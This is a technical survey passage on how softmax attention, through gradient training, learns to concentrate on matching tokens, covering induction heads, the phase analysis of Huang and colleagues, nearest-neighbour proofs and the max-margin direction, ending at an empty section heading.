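# How Softmax Attention Learns to Concentrate on Matching Tokens: Proofs about In-Context Learning and the Evidence from Induction Heads

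## Attention, token matching and what the proofs try to show

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each one, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights until these predictions are good, and after that the weights stay fixed. A trained model can still learn something new from its prompt. Suppose a prompt labels a dozen sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the complaints, and then gives one more complaint without a label. A language model will usually output "bar", even though its training did not link that word to complaints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) showed this with models of three to four billion parameters. Using information in the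 prompt to make a prediction, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The alternative is in-weights learning, where the model's prediction relies on associations that training stored in the weights.

One simple way for a model to learn in context is to look up earlier tokens that match the current one and read off what came with them. Two groups of researchers have studied this lookup, mostly separately. The first group examines the internal workings of trained models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found a pair of components that performs the lookup in very small transformers and named the second an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then tracked these heads during the training of larger language models.

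The second group proves theorems about training. Its work on softmax attention, the kind that real language models use, began with *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023). Huang, Cheng and Liang describe theirs as the first such analysis for in-context learning. A year earlier, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) had published a proof for image classification in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, but attention in their model depended only on where a patch sat in the image, so it could not match patches by content. The later proofs try to show that ordinary gradient training, on simplified models and data, ends with nearly all of the attention on the matching tokens.

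### A single attention head

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another. Write x₁, …, x_N for the vectors at the positions a head can draw on, and q for the vector of the query token, the token at the position where the model must predict. The head first computes one number per position, the attention logit:

ℓᵢ = xᵢᵀ W q

Here xᵢ plays the part of the key vector and W is the key-query matrix. The softmax then turns the logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

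αᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_N))

Finally the head multiplies each xᵢ by a second matrix V, which gives that position's value vector, and outputs the weighted average:

output = α₁Vx₁ + … + α_N Vx_N

In textbooks, the head has separate key and query matrices and takes the dot product of W_K xᵢ and W_Q q. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that only the product W_KᵀW_Q affects the result, so one merged matrix describes the same computation.

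W determines where the head attends, and V determines what information it outputs from there. Most of the proofs rely on this separation, keeping V fixed and analyzing how W changes during training.

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax weights, so only differences between logits matter. The weights must also sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues examined, an induction head with nothing to match put its attention on a special token at the start of the text. Later work calls such a token an attention sink.

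### Two prompt formats

Theorists mostly use one of two kinds of prompt. The first is a list of labelled examples followed by an unlabelled input:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_query

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) defines what it means for a model to learn a class of functions in context. Each prompt uses a fresh random function f from the class and random inputs xᵢ, with labels yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The model learns the class in context if its average error in predicting f(x_query) over such prompts is below a chosen ε. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on such prompts, using linear functions of 20 variables. Its normalized squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to that of least squares, the best possible method for that problem.

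Inputs drawn from a continuous distribution never repeat, so that experiment contains no exact matches. Huang and colleagues instead made each xᵢ one of K fixed vectors, which therefore recur within a prompt. The label is still a linear function of the input, with new coefficients for every prompt. Because the K vectors are at right angles and the coefficients have no preferred direction, the labels on the other vectors are uncorrelated with the one the model needs. This turns the regression problem into a lookup, in which the model should find the earlier copies of x_query and return their label. Each xᵢ also shares a single column of the input matrix with its yᵢ, so a head that attends to the right xᵢ also gets its label.

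The second format is a plain sequence of tokens, "A B … A", where the correct next token is B. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, associative recall, in which the context is a list of pairs, the query is the first member of one pair, and the answer is the second. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) embeds the same problem in sequences that are closer to text. These sequences follow the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few trigger letters are always followed by particular output letters, and those output letters change from one sequence to the next.

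Here A and B sit at different positions, and attending to the earlier A retrieves only A, so an earlier step has to join each token to its neighbour. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports this step in a trained two-layer network. When inputs and labels arrived as alternating tokens, the first softmax layer learned to copy neighbouring tokens together, and the second layer worked on the merged result. The labelled-example format, at least as Huang and colleagues encode it, is the token-sequence problem with the joining already done, which is a large part of why it is easier to prove things about.

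### An induction head on one sentence

Olsson and colleagues use the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …". If every word is one token, the query token is the second "cat".

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, regardless of what the words are. At "sat", it adds the identity of "cat" to the vector there, using separate directions so that it does not overwrite "sat". The vector now encodes both the current word, "sat", and the previous word, "cat". The head does the same at all the other positions.

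In a later layer, the induction head compares the query token, "cat", with these records of predecessors. The token "sat" gets a high logit and most of the attention because its predecessor was "cat". The first "cat" does not, because its predecessor was "The". In effect, the previous-token head has shifted every key along by one position, so the query "cat" matches the token after the first "cat".

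In the copying step, the head's value matrix carries the identity of "sat" to the final position and raises the model's output for "sat". If the model writes "sat", the same steps lead from "sat" to "on", then to "the", so the pair of heads tends to reproduce whole passages. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by the last two steps, which they call prefix matching and copying, and test for both on repeated sequences of random tokens. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the pair needs two layers because B and the second A have no information in common at the start.

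### Sameness as a component of the weights

The middle step needs a head whose logit goes up whenever two tokens are the same, whichever token it is. Papers use different symbols for this component, which we call the "token-match feature". It is simplest when the token vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. If W = aI, where I is the identity matrix, the logit for a token with vector u and a query with vector v is a·uᵀv, which equals a if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. In an induction head, v represents the query's own token and u represents the predecessor recorded in the key.

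Musat and colleagues compare this identity matrix with another building block, a matrix C that maps each token to a fixed partner. C stores these associations as in-weights knowledge. If the words in the vocabulary are consistently swapped around, the identity matrix still finds the right match, but C maps tokens to the wrong partners. This is why a head that checks whether tokens are the same can handle tokens that never appeared in its training data.

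However, a head can appear to compare tokens by sameness without doing so in general. A sum of separate terms, one for each token that appeared as a query in training, acts exactly like the identity on those tokens and does nothing for the rest. Bietti and colleagues saw something similar. The second-layer head was active only for the trigger letters when these stayed the same throughout training, but it was active for every repeated letter when the triggers varied.

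The number of matches also affects the head's output. With one match, the weighted average reduces to a single value vector, which the head retrieves. With several, the head averages over them. If all the matching tokens carry the same label, as in the prompts of Huang and colleagues, the average is that label. Otherwise, it reflects how often each label occurs. Suppose "A" occurred four times, three times before B and once before C. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the four followers outputs three parts B to one part C, which is a sensible estimate of what comes next. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes such a head in an eight-layer transformer. Two earlier layers each attended to the previous token, which gave every position a record of the two tokens before it. A head in layer 5 then appeared to attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the latest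 pair.

In most of the theorems, concentration means that the total attention weight on matching tokens approaches 1, however that weight is divided among them.

### How large a logit advantage concentration takes

Suppose the context has N tokens, of which a fraction p match the query token. Give each matching token the logit a and all the others the logit 0; since only differences count, the 0 costs nothing. Before normalization each match contributes exp(a) and each non-match contributes 1. The matches together contribute pN·exp(a), the rest (1 − p)N, and N cancels:

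total weight on matches = p·eᵃ / (p·eᵃ + 1 − p)

At a = 0 this is simply p, which is what uniform attention gives. Solving for a shows what a target weight m requires:

a = ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(m/(1 − m))

The first term is the part of a needed to offset the rarity of matching tokens, and the second is the part needed to concentrate attention on them. If one token in a hundred matches (p = 0.01), the rarity term is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, which alone gives the matches only half the total weight. Reaching 90% needs a ≈ 6.8 and reaching 99% needs a ≈ 9.2. Each further tenfold cut in the weight on non-matching tokens adds about 2.3 to the required a. A tenfold drop in p also adds about 2.3 once p is small, so a head with a single match in a thousand tokens needs a ≈ 9.1 to reach 90%.

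These numbers are modest because softmax weights grow exponentially with the logits, and the same exponential appears throughout the literature. In Tian and colleagues' work, each distinct token has its own frequency and logit, and its share of the attention is its frequency times exp(logit), divided by the sum of these products over all distinct tokens. The formula above is the case with only two groups. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a one-sided version, which bounds the total weight on tokens other than the correct one by roughly the number of tokens in the context times an exponential that shrinks as the logit gap grows.

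Gao and Gao tested whether real heads behave this way, using the sentence-labelling prompts described at the start. In these prompts, a match is a label whose sentence belongs to the same class as the query sentence, so the heads compare classes, while in the simple theory they compare tokens. Their formula has extra terms in the denominator for the attention sink and the remaining tokens. They fitted its constants separately to each head on prompts with twelve labelled sentences. The fitted formula came within 0.1 of the measured weight on matches for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. The same constants did fairly well on prompts with one example per class, but they failed on prompts with eighteen labelled sentences, where the formula predicted too much weight on matches for more than nine in ten heads.

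The reason is that a head's total weight on the matches was nearly fixed. One head gave 0.18 to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so extra matches split about the same weight among more labels. The formula is true by arithmetic, but in these models *a* is not constant for a given head, and using its value from one prompt length at another will overestimate concentration.

### What a theorem about training establishes

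Weights that make a transformer match tokens are easy to write down; W = aI with a large a was enough above. A result of that kind, which shows that suitable weights exist, is called a representation theorem. A training-dynamics theorem shows that training reaches such weights. It assumes a particular distribution of prompts, architecture, set of starting weights and update rule, usually gradient descent, and bounds the number of steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum and the attention weight on matching tokens close to 1. In the theorem of Huang and colleagues, for instance, the number of steps grows only polynomially with K and 1/ε.

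Tian and colleagues observe that nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques can also approximate any function, but often do far worse than transformers in practice. The existence of good weights therefore explains rather little about why transformers perform well.

Jelassi and colleagues give a sharper example, using artificial images whose patches fall into groups. Each image's label depends on one group, whose patches all carry the same signal. They prove that a one-layer transformer can classify these images almost perfectly even if its attention ignores the groups. They also prove that gradient descent does learn the groups in their simplified model. Because low error is possible either way, only an analysis of training could show whether the model would learn the groups. The outcome also depends on the data. When they filled the patches with random noise and computed the labels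 by a rule that used the groups, a trained model reached a small test error without learning the groups.

These proofs are hard because the softmax makes every attention weight depend on every logit, and because the loss is not convex in W. Nearly all of them therefore make some of the same few simplifications.

The first assumption is that token vectors are orthonormal, so raising the logit for one pair of tokens doesn't affect other pairs. The vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens cannot be exactly orthonormal in fewer than 50,000 dimensions, but Bietti and colleagues note that random vectors in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, or roughly 0.01 when d is 10,000. The assumption is weaker for trained models, because their vectors are not random. Related words may have related vectors, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that much in-context learning relies on approximate matches, which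 orthonormal vectors rule out.

Merging the key and query matrices removes a redundancy, since only their product affects the output, but it also changes training. With two separate matrices, the gradient of each is proportional to the other, so if both started at zero, neither would ever move, whereas a single merged matrix can move away from zero immediately. Bietti and colleagues get a similar effect by fixing the query matrix to the identity, and they acknowledge that this changes the gradient dynamics.

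Huang and colleagues fix the value matrix so that it passes labels through unchanged, which lets their analysis concentrate on where attention goes. They argue that a softmax average needs no rescaling because its weights already sum to 1. But this means their theorem assumes the copying half of the mechanism and derives only the matching half.

Starting W at zero makes all logits equal, so attention begins uniform and the weight on matches begins at exactly p. The usual justification for this is that small random weights are nearly zero anyway, which is reasonable for one head with one solution to find. It is less reasonable when several circuits could solve the same task, because Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights then determine which circuit forms.

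The population loss averages over all possible prompts instead of a finite sample. This removes sampling noise, and any symmetry of the data carries over exactly to the gradient. If the tokens are interchangeable, their match logits stay equal throughout training, so a single number a can represent thousands of them. A proof that uses only the population loss does not show how many training prompts a model needs. Jelassi and colleagues prove their result for both the population loss and a finite sample.

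The last restriction is depth. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reviews earlier proofs and identifies only two that go beyond one layer. Both use staged training, which updates one layer while the others stay frozen. That count omits the 2025 paper by Muşat and colleagues, which follows two layers as they train together, although its results on timing allow only three numbers in the whole network to vary.

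## How one attention layer learns to favour matching tokens

The 2023 proof by Huang and colleagues is still the clearest account of how attention learns to match tokens, because it reduces training to a few numbers per token type. Most later single-layer proofs keep its outline and drop one or two of its assumptions.

### The model and its logits

Huang and colleagues use K orthonormal vectors, v₁, …, v_K, as inputs and call them features. Each of the N examples in a prompt has input v_k with probability p_k, and so does the query. An input x has the label w·x, where the coefficient vector w is drawn for each prompt from a distribution with mean zero and identity covariance.

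With orthonormal features, any list of K labels is a linear function of the input, because w can be the sum of the features, each multiplied by its label. Linearity therefore doesn't limit which labels the features can have. The labels are restricted by the requirement that they be uncorrelated across features and equally variable.

The value matrix is fixed and training changes only Q, the block of the key-query matrix that compares inputs with inputs, so labels never influence the attention weights. A mask stops the query from attending to itself. Gradient descent with learning rate η starts from Q = 0 and reduces the population loss, which is half the mean squared error.

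For a query v_k, two kinds of number determine the attention:

A_k = v_kᵀ Q v_k, the logit of every token that matches the query

B_{k,n} = v_nᵀ Q v_k, the logit of every token that carries a different feature v_n

Huang and colleagues call both "bilinear attention weights". They are inputs to the softmax, so we call A_k the match logit and the B_{k,n} off-target logits. Let s_n be the total attention weight on all tokens that carry v_n. The model's prediction is the sum of s_n (w·v_n) over all features, and it is correct when s_k = 1.

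### What one training step changes

The prediction error on a query v_k is w·(v_k − Σ s_n v_n). Squaring it and averaging over w leaves the squared length of the vector in brackets, which for orthonormal features is

(1 − s_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} s_m²

The labels have dropped out, so the loss depends only on how the head divides its attention. Differentiating with respect to Q gives the lemma on which the rest of the proof relies:

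change in A_k = η · E[ 1{query = v_k} · s_k · ( (1 − s_k)² + Σ_{m≠k} s_m² ) ]

change in B_{k,n} = η · E[ 1{query = v_k} · s_n · ( Σ_{m≠k} s_m² − s_n − s_k(1 − s_k) ) ]

E is the average over prompts, and 1{query = v_k} equals 1 when the query is v_k and 0 otherwise.

Because of the indicator, the match logit A_k changes only on prompts whose query is v_k, so it grows slowly when that query is rare. The factor s_k comes from the softmax. Changing the logit of tokens that receive little attention has little effect on the output, so the gradient is small too. As s_k increases, this factor makes s_k rise faster. The large bracket is the remaining squared error. No factor in the product can be negative, so A_k never falls.

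An off-target logit can rise or fall. The term −s_n lowers it in proportion to the attention that v_n already receives. The term −s_k(1 − s_k) lowers it because attention on v_n leaves less for the match. The term Σ s_m² raises it because, when one wrong feature holds a large share of the attention, moving some of that share to other wrong features reduces the expected squared error. Errors on uncorrelated labels partly cancel in an average. Attention can therefore shift for a while from a wrong feature that has a lot of it to one that has little.

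### Equally common features

Let K = 100 and let every feature have probability 0.01. Before training, attention is uniform, so in a long prompt each s is also about 0.01. The sum of squares over the 99 wrong features is 0.0099, and with η = 1 the first step gives:

change in A_k = 0.01 × 0.01 × (0.9801 + 0.0099) ≈ 9.9×10⁻⁵

change in each B_{k,n} = 0.01 × 0.01 × (0.0099 − 0.01 − 0.0099) ≈ −1×10⁻⁶

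The match logit grows about 100 times faster than any off-target logit shrinks, and the 99 decreases together exactly offset its increase. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this balance holds throughout training on the same model.

Because the off-target logits stay close together, the update for A_k is nearly proportional to s_k(1 − s_k)². The update is small at the start, grows to about 15 times its initial size when the matching tokens receive a third of the attention, and falls back to near its initial size when they receive 90%. At 99%, it is about a hundredth of its initial size.

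This rise and fall produces two phases. In the first, A_k grows to about log K (4.6 for K = 100), the rarity term from the logit formula in the previous section. At that value, the matching tokens receive roughly half of the attention. In the second phase, the remaining error shrinks, and the gradient shrinks with it.

If we treat the steps as continuous and give every feature exactly its expected share of the prompt, the matching tokens receive half of the attention after about 11,300 steps, 90% after another 7,000, and 99% after a further 500,000. The first figure is close to K², and the last is close to K/(2(1 − s_k)²).

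The theorem for this case has the same two parts. It assumes that every p_k is of order 1/K, that N is at least polynomial in K, and that log(1/ε) is small compared with a power of log K. After at most

T* = O( K² log K / η + K log(K/√ε) / (εη) )

steps, the loss is within ε of its minimum. On a new prompt whose query is v_k, with probability exponentially close to 1 in a power of K, the attention satisfies (1 − s_k)² ≤ O(ε). Up to a constant, ε = 10⁻⁴ therefore leaves about 1% of the attention on wrong tokens. For a fixed K the theorem doesn't cover arbitrarily small ε, although the match logit would keep growing without limit if training continued.

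The minimum loss is slightly above zero because a prompt occasionally contains no copy of the query's feature. The best this head can do then is spread its attention evenly over the other features. Such prompts are so rare when prompts are long that the minimum loss is exponentially small.

The condition on N is much stricter than "polynomial" suggests. The appendix requires N to be far larger than K³, so that each feature's share of the prompt stays close to its expected value. With 100 features, the prompt must contain well over a million examples, although 1,000 would already include about ten copies of each feature. The condition comes from the probability bound in the proof, and nothing in the update formulas suggests that learning requires prompts this long.

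### One dominant feature

Now suppose that v₁ has probability 0.5 and that 100 rare features have probability 0.005 each. If the query is one of the rare features, v_k, attention starts with half of its weight on v₁. The first step with η = 1 gives:

change in A_k ≈ 3.1×10⁻⁵

change in B_{k,1} ≈ −6.3×10⁻⁴

change in B_{k,n} for each other rare feature ≈ +6×10⁻⁶

The logit for the common feature v₁ falls about 20 times as fast as the match logit rises. The sign in the last line is positive because of the averaging effect. As attention leaves v₁, some of it moves to the wrong rare features, but the match logit rises about five times as fast as theirs.

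This lead is temporary because the update for B_{k,1} contains s₁ both as the factor in front and inside the bracket, so it shrinks roughly as the square of the attention on v₁. Once B_{k,1} drops to −½ log K, that attention is of order 1/√K, and both updates are of order 1/K². In the example, lowering B_{k,1} to −2.3 and leaving the other logits at zero makes the two updates 3.8×10⁻⁵ and 4.5×10⁻⁵ in size. After that, the match logit grows faster.

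Huang and colleagues divide the training of a rare feature into four phases. The last column of the table gives upper bounds.

| Phase | What happens | Logits or attention at the end | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | B_{k,1} falls quickly | B_{k,1} about −0.49 log K, A_k still near zero | K^1.98 log K / η |
| II | The growth of A_k overtakes the fall of B_{k,1} | A_k at least 0.5 log K, B_{k,1} almost unchanged | K² log K / η |
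| III | A_k grows quickly | A_k at least log K | K^1.5 log K / η |
| IV | The remaining error shrinks | (1 − s_k)² of order ε | K log(K/√ε) / (εη) |

Exponents such as 1.98 leave some room for the inequalities in the proof, and the boundaries between phases are sharp only when K is large. The order of events is more useful than these details. For most of the first phase, someone who measured only the attention on matching tokens would see little progress, even though the head is steadily removing the main obstacle to that attention growing.

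For queries about the common feature v₁, matching tokens start with half of the attention, so training begins in the final phase. At the first step, the match logit for v₁ grows about 2,000 times faster than the match logit for a rare feature.

The theorem here assumes p₁ of constant order, all other p_k of order 1/K, and the same conditions on N and ε as before. It measures the error separately for each query feature. For the common feature, the error comes within ε of its minimum after at most O(log(1/√ε)/(ηε)) steps. For the rare features, this takes at most O(K² log K/η + K log(K/√ε)/(εη)) steps. This is the same bound as in the balanced case, even though the dominant feature adds phases. The rare features also end with (1 − s_k)² ≤ O(ε).

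### New label functions and new features

After training, the head can predict labels for functions that never appeared in its training prompts. Once s_k is near 1, the head's prediction is close to w·v_k for any w of moderate size, because the head reads the label from the prompt and has stored nothing about w. Since any labelling of the K features is linear, this covers every function on them.

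The same argument does not extend to new features. A_k changes only when v_k is the query, so the layer learns to match features one at a time.

Deng and colleagues worked out what happens when the test prompts use a different set of K orthonormal features. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that every feature appears equally often in a prompt. Let v̄ be the sum of the training features divided by √K, and let P be the projection onto the space that those features span. Their formulas amount to

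Q = c · (P − v̄v̄ᵀ)

where c is a positive number that grows as training continues. A new feature u then has a match logit of c(|Pu|² − (u·v̄)²). If all the new features are at right angles to the trained ones, every logit is zero and each feature receives 1/K of the attention, exactly as before training.

Matching can also fail inside the trained space. If the query equals v̄, which is built entirely from familiar features, both terms are 1 and the match logit is again zero. This happens because each training step changes A_k and the B_{k,n} by amounts that add up to zero, so Q never gains a component along v̄. For small shifts within the trained space, however, the error stays of order ε.

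Deng and colleagues also trained the head further on the new features and studied the effect on the old ones. They assumed that each new feature u_k overlaps only with its old counterpart v_k, with inner product γ_k. Further training raises the old match logit by γ_k² times the gain in the new one, so it never weakens the old match directly. But the old off-target logit between features k and n changes in proportion to γ_kγ_n, so wrong tokens can gain attention if the two overlaps have opposite signs. In a simulation with two features, one of which stayed the same, performance on the old features got worse when the other feature's γ was close to −1 and improved when it was positive or slightly negative.

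Rotating the internal vectors of BERT, an older language model, produced similar error curves in a paraphrase recognition task. This is weak evidence about matching because the task's prompts contain no labelled examples for attention to concentrate on.

### Inputs that never repeat

The dependence on trained features comes largely from the data. If the training inputs cover every direction evenly, the same kind of training has to produce a match that works in every direction. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions. No two inputs are identical, so the target is the label of the example closest to the query. The labels are +1 or −1 and can be random, regardless of position, which makes the regions where each label is correct very irregular.

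On a unit sphere, the squared distance between x and q is 2 − 2xᵀq, so the example nearest to q has the largest inner product with it. A key-query block equal to ξ₁I gives each example the logit ξ₁xᵀq, which is a version of the token-match feature that measures similarity instead of equality. As ξ₁ grows, the softmax puts nearly all its weight on the nearest example.

The proof that training produces this block uses symmetry. Rotating all the inputs together doesn't change their distribution, so the gradient must also be unchanged by any rotation, and here only multiples of the identity have that property. Two numbers, ξ₁ and ξ₂, are enough to describe all (d + 2)² entries of the key-query matrix throughout training.

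The second number limits how much the query attends to itself, which Huang and colleagues prevented with their mask. This attention is a complication because the query is its own nearest neighbour but carries a placeholder label of 0. An extra coordinate marks the query, and −ξ₂ is the penalty on that coordinate. Li, Cao and colleagues start the penalty above 2 log(Nd), so the query's attention to itself is already low when training begins. They prove that the loss converges to zero when N is at least of order √d log d, but the theorem does not give the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss.

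The trained head also works on other distributions over the sphere, including ones in which the inputs depend on each other, provided there is a margin, meaning that the nearest example is clearly closer than any example with a different label. When two examples with opposite labels are almost equally close, their logits are almost equal, and separating them takes a very large ξ₁. In experiments with 16 to 64 examples in 8 or 16 dimensions, the error fell much faster on test data with a margin than on the uniform training data. Those runs used random starting weights and small batches, so the large initial penalty seems to be an assumption that simplifies the proof.

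A follow-up paper, *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, confirms this by starting the whole key-query matrix at zero and proving that the penalty develops during training. In this version, each token also has a randomly assigned position vector, orthogonal to all the others. Training produces a coefficient α for similarity between inputs, which tends to +∞, and a coefficient β for overlap between positions, which tends to −∞. Their ratio β/α tends to −2.

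The ratio follows from comparing two logits. The query's logit with itself is α + β, while the nearest example's is α·xᵀq. Since xᵀq can be anywhere above −1, the query's logit is certain to be the lower of the two only if β is below −2α. While the penalty is weaker than that, training strengthens it relative to α. Once it is stronger, its gradient becomes exponentially small and α grows relative to it.

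The position vectors also let the head find more than one neighbour. The paper proves that no fixed choice of value and key-query matrices lets a single pass always return the majority label of the nearest three examples, or of any larger odd number up to N − 2. Roughly, sharp attention returns only the first neighbour, while flatter attention also gives weight to examples that should not count. If the model instead writes out intermediate steps, each step adds one neighbour's label to a running total and records its position. The penalty β then keeps attention away from that neighbour at the next step. Training on the first step alone is enough to produce the whole procedure. The value matrix stays fixed in both nearest-neighbour proofs.

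### Features that overlap

Real token vectors are neither orthonormal nor spread evenly over a sphere. Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, assume only that the K features are all roughly the same distance Δ apart. Their labels come from a possibly nonlinear function whose steepness is at most L. The function must also be non-degenerate, meaning that each feature has at least one other whose label differs from its own by about as much as L allows. Without such a condition, attending to the wrong feature might not increase the loss, so training would not push the layer to separate it from the right one.

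The match logit again grows throughout training. Its gradient is proportional to

s_k (1 − s_k)² · L²Δ²

averaged over prompts with the query v_k. The first part is the same as in the balanced case above. The new factor L²Δ² is the squared size of a typical difference between labels: the more a wrong label costs, the faster attention moves to the right one. Off-target logits drift downwards more slowly and can oscillate. At the end, 1 − s_k is of order ε and the loss is of order ε², for functions that were not in training as well.

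The number of training steps depends on whether L is above or below a threshold of order 1/(Δδ), where δ is the amount by which a feature's share of the prompt may differ from its expected value. Below the threshold, training takes about K log(K/ε)/(ηδ²L²Δ²) steps. Above it, the bound has an extra factor of 1/ε and a slightly larger logarithm.

These bounds don't imply faster learning, although they contain K where Huang and colleagues have K². At uniform attention, s_k is about 1/K, and the chance that the query is v_k is also about 1/K, so the gradient formula gives a first step of order 1/K², as before. At that rate, the logit takes about K² log K steps to reach log K.

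In their main experiment, Li, Duan and Liang used four features in 15 dimensions, with cosine functions as labels. Attention on the match approached 1, and larger L gave faster training. The model included a feedforward network and layer normalisation, which the proof leaves out. A linear function can fit any labels on four independent vectors, so this experiment is better evidence about overlapping features than about nonlinearity. The proof still requires prompt lengths of at least order K³, and it treats every input as an exact copy of one of the K features.

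### Training the other matrices as well

All the results so far fix the value matrix. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, remove this restriction for a classification problem. They train separate query, key and value matrices together with the first layer of a small ReLU network applied to the head's output. Only the network's final output weights stay fixed.

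Their inputs are also closer to real tokens, because each combines something that matters with something that doesn't:

x = μ_j + κν_k

Here μ_j is one of M₁ relevant patterns, ν_k is an irrelevant pattern, and κ is a random number no larger than ½ in absolute value. All the patterns are orthogonal and have the same length. In each task, one relevant pattern has the label +1, another has the label −1, and inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels. To answer a query, the head has to find examples with the same relevant pattern, whether or not the irrelevant patterns match.

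Li, Wang and colleagues prove that the trained head places total attention of at least 1 − Θ(1/M₁^C) on examples that share the query's relevant pattern, where C can be any constant above 1. The query and key matrices each stretch the relevant pattern to a length of order √(log M₁), so the match logit is of order log M₁. As in the balanced case, the logarithm appears because the logit has to offset the number of competing patterns. The attention head thus learns to do the matching, while the ReLU network learns to read off the label, since its important neurons respond to the label and treat all relevant patterns about equally.

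There are M₁(M₁ − 1) possible tasks, and training on M₁ of them can be enough for all the rest, provided that each pattern appears equally often with each label. The one-layer experiments used six training tasks and 24 new ones. The theorem gives the number of training prompts as well as steps, because it uses random batches instead of the population loss. Prompts can also be far shorter than K³, since the required length grows only with log M₁ if a constant fraction of the examples carry the task's two patterns. These prompts concentrate on the patterns that the query will need, so the two length conditions describe different problems.

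New relevant patterns also work if they combine the trained ones with coefficients that add up to at least 1. In tests on a three-layer version of GPT-2, the error stayed below 0.01 when the sum was at least 1 and rose when the sum was smaller. This fits the result of Deng and colleagues that directions outside the trained space have no useful match.

The main reservation is that a weak token-match feature is present before training starts. The query and key matrices begin with a small positive number, at most 0.2, along the part of the diagonal that handles inputs, and zeros elsewhere, so their product is a small multiple of the identity. With the pattern length of 3 used in the experiments, two inputs with the same relevant pattern can start with an extra logit of up to 0.36, which gives a matching example up to about 1.4 times the attention of a non-matching one. Separate query and key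 matrices do need a nonzero start, but this particular choice also steers training towards the solution. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent strengthens a weak match and learns to use it, whereas Huang and colleagues show that a match can develop without any initial preference for matching tokens, with the value matrix given.

Two more recent papers train the value weights from less favourable starting points, though neither model learns to pick out matching tokens. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train the value and key-query matrices together on noisy labels and prove that the excess loss after T steps is of order exactly 1/T. Attention in their model depends only on position, as in the image model of Jelassi and colleagues. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), attention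 depends on content and training starts from random weights, but on Gaussian regression the heads learn a form of gradient descent over the examples instead of concentrating on one match. Deng and colleagues extend their content-matching analysis to labels with random errors, again with a fixed value matrix.

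## How sharp the attention becomes and what limits it

Softmax attention never ignores a token completely, because an exponential is never zero. Call the gap between the match's logit and a wrong token's logit the margin over that token. With a single match in the context, its attention weight is

1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−margin) over all wrong tokens)

This equals 1 only if every margin is infinite, which no finite key-query matrix can achieve. So if the loss is lowest at perfect attention, gradient descent never reaches a minimum. The matrix keeps growing, but ever more slowly, because the gradient shrinks with the remaining error.

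A single margin a shows how slow this is. The output error is proportional to exp(−a), so the squared-error loss and its gradient are both proportional to exp(−2a). Solving da/dτ = exp(−2a), where τ is training time, gives a ≈ ½ ln τ. The attention on wrong tokens then falls as 1/√τ, so each tenfold cut multiplies the total training time by 100. This is why, in the balanced case of Huang and colleagues, going from 90% to 99% took far longer than everything before it. If the loss is instead the negative logarithm of the match's attention weight (a cross-entropy loss), the gradient is proportional to exp(−a). The margin then grows as ln τ, and each tenfold cut multiplies the total training time by only 10.

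Since the size of the matrix never settles, theorists ask about its direction, meaning the matrix divided by its size.

### The max-margin matrix

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, write the match margin of a key-query matrix W as

margin_t(W) = (x_j − x_t)ᵀ W q

where q is the query, x_j is the token that matches it and x_t is any other token, or distractor. The max-margin matrix is the smallest W, measured by the sum of its squared entries, that gives every distractor in every training prompt a margin of at least 1. Put differently, among all matrices of the same size, it points in the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Only the distractors with a margin of exactly 1, called support vectors, determine it.

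Suppose the K tokens are orthonormal and each serves as a query, with all the others as distractors. The smallest matrix that gives margins of 1 assigns the match a logit of 1 − 1/K and every other token a logit of −1/K. In the notation of the previous section, this matrix is P − v̄v̄ᵀ, the same direction that Deng and colleagues found for gradient descent on equally common features. The identity matrix also gives margins of 1 but is slightly larger, since its squared entries add up to K instead of K − 1. In this symmetric case, gradient descent moves in the max-margin direction from the first step.

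### Matching random vectors

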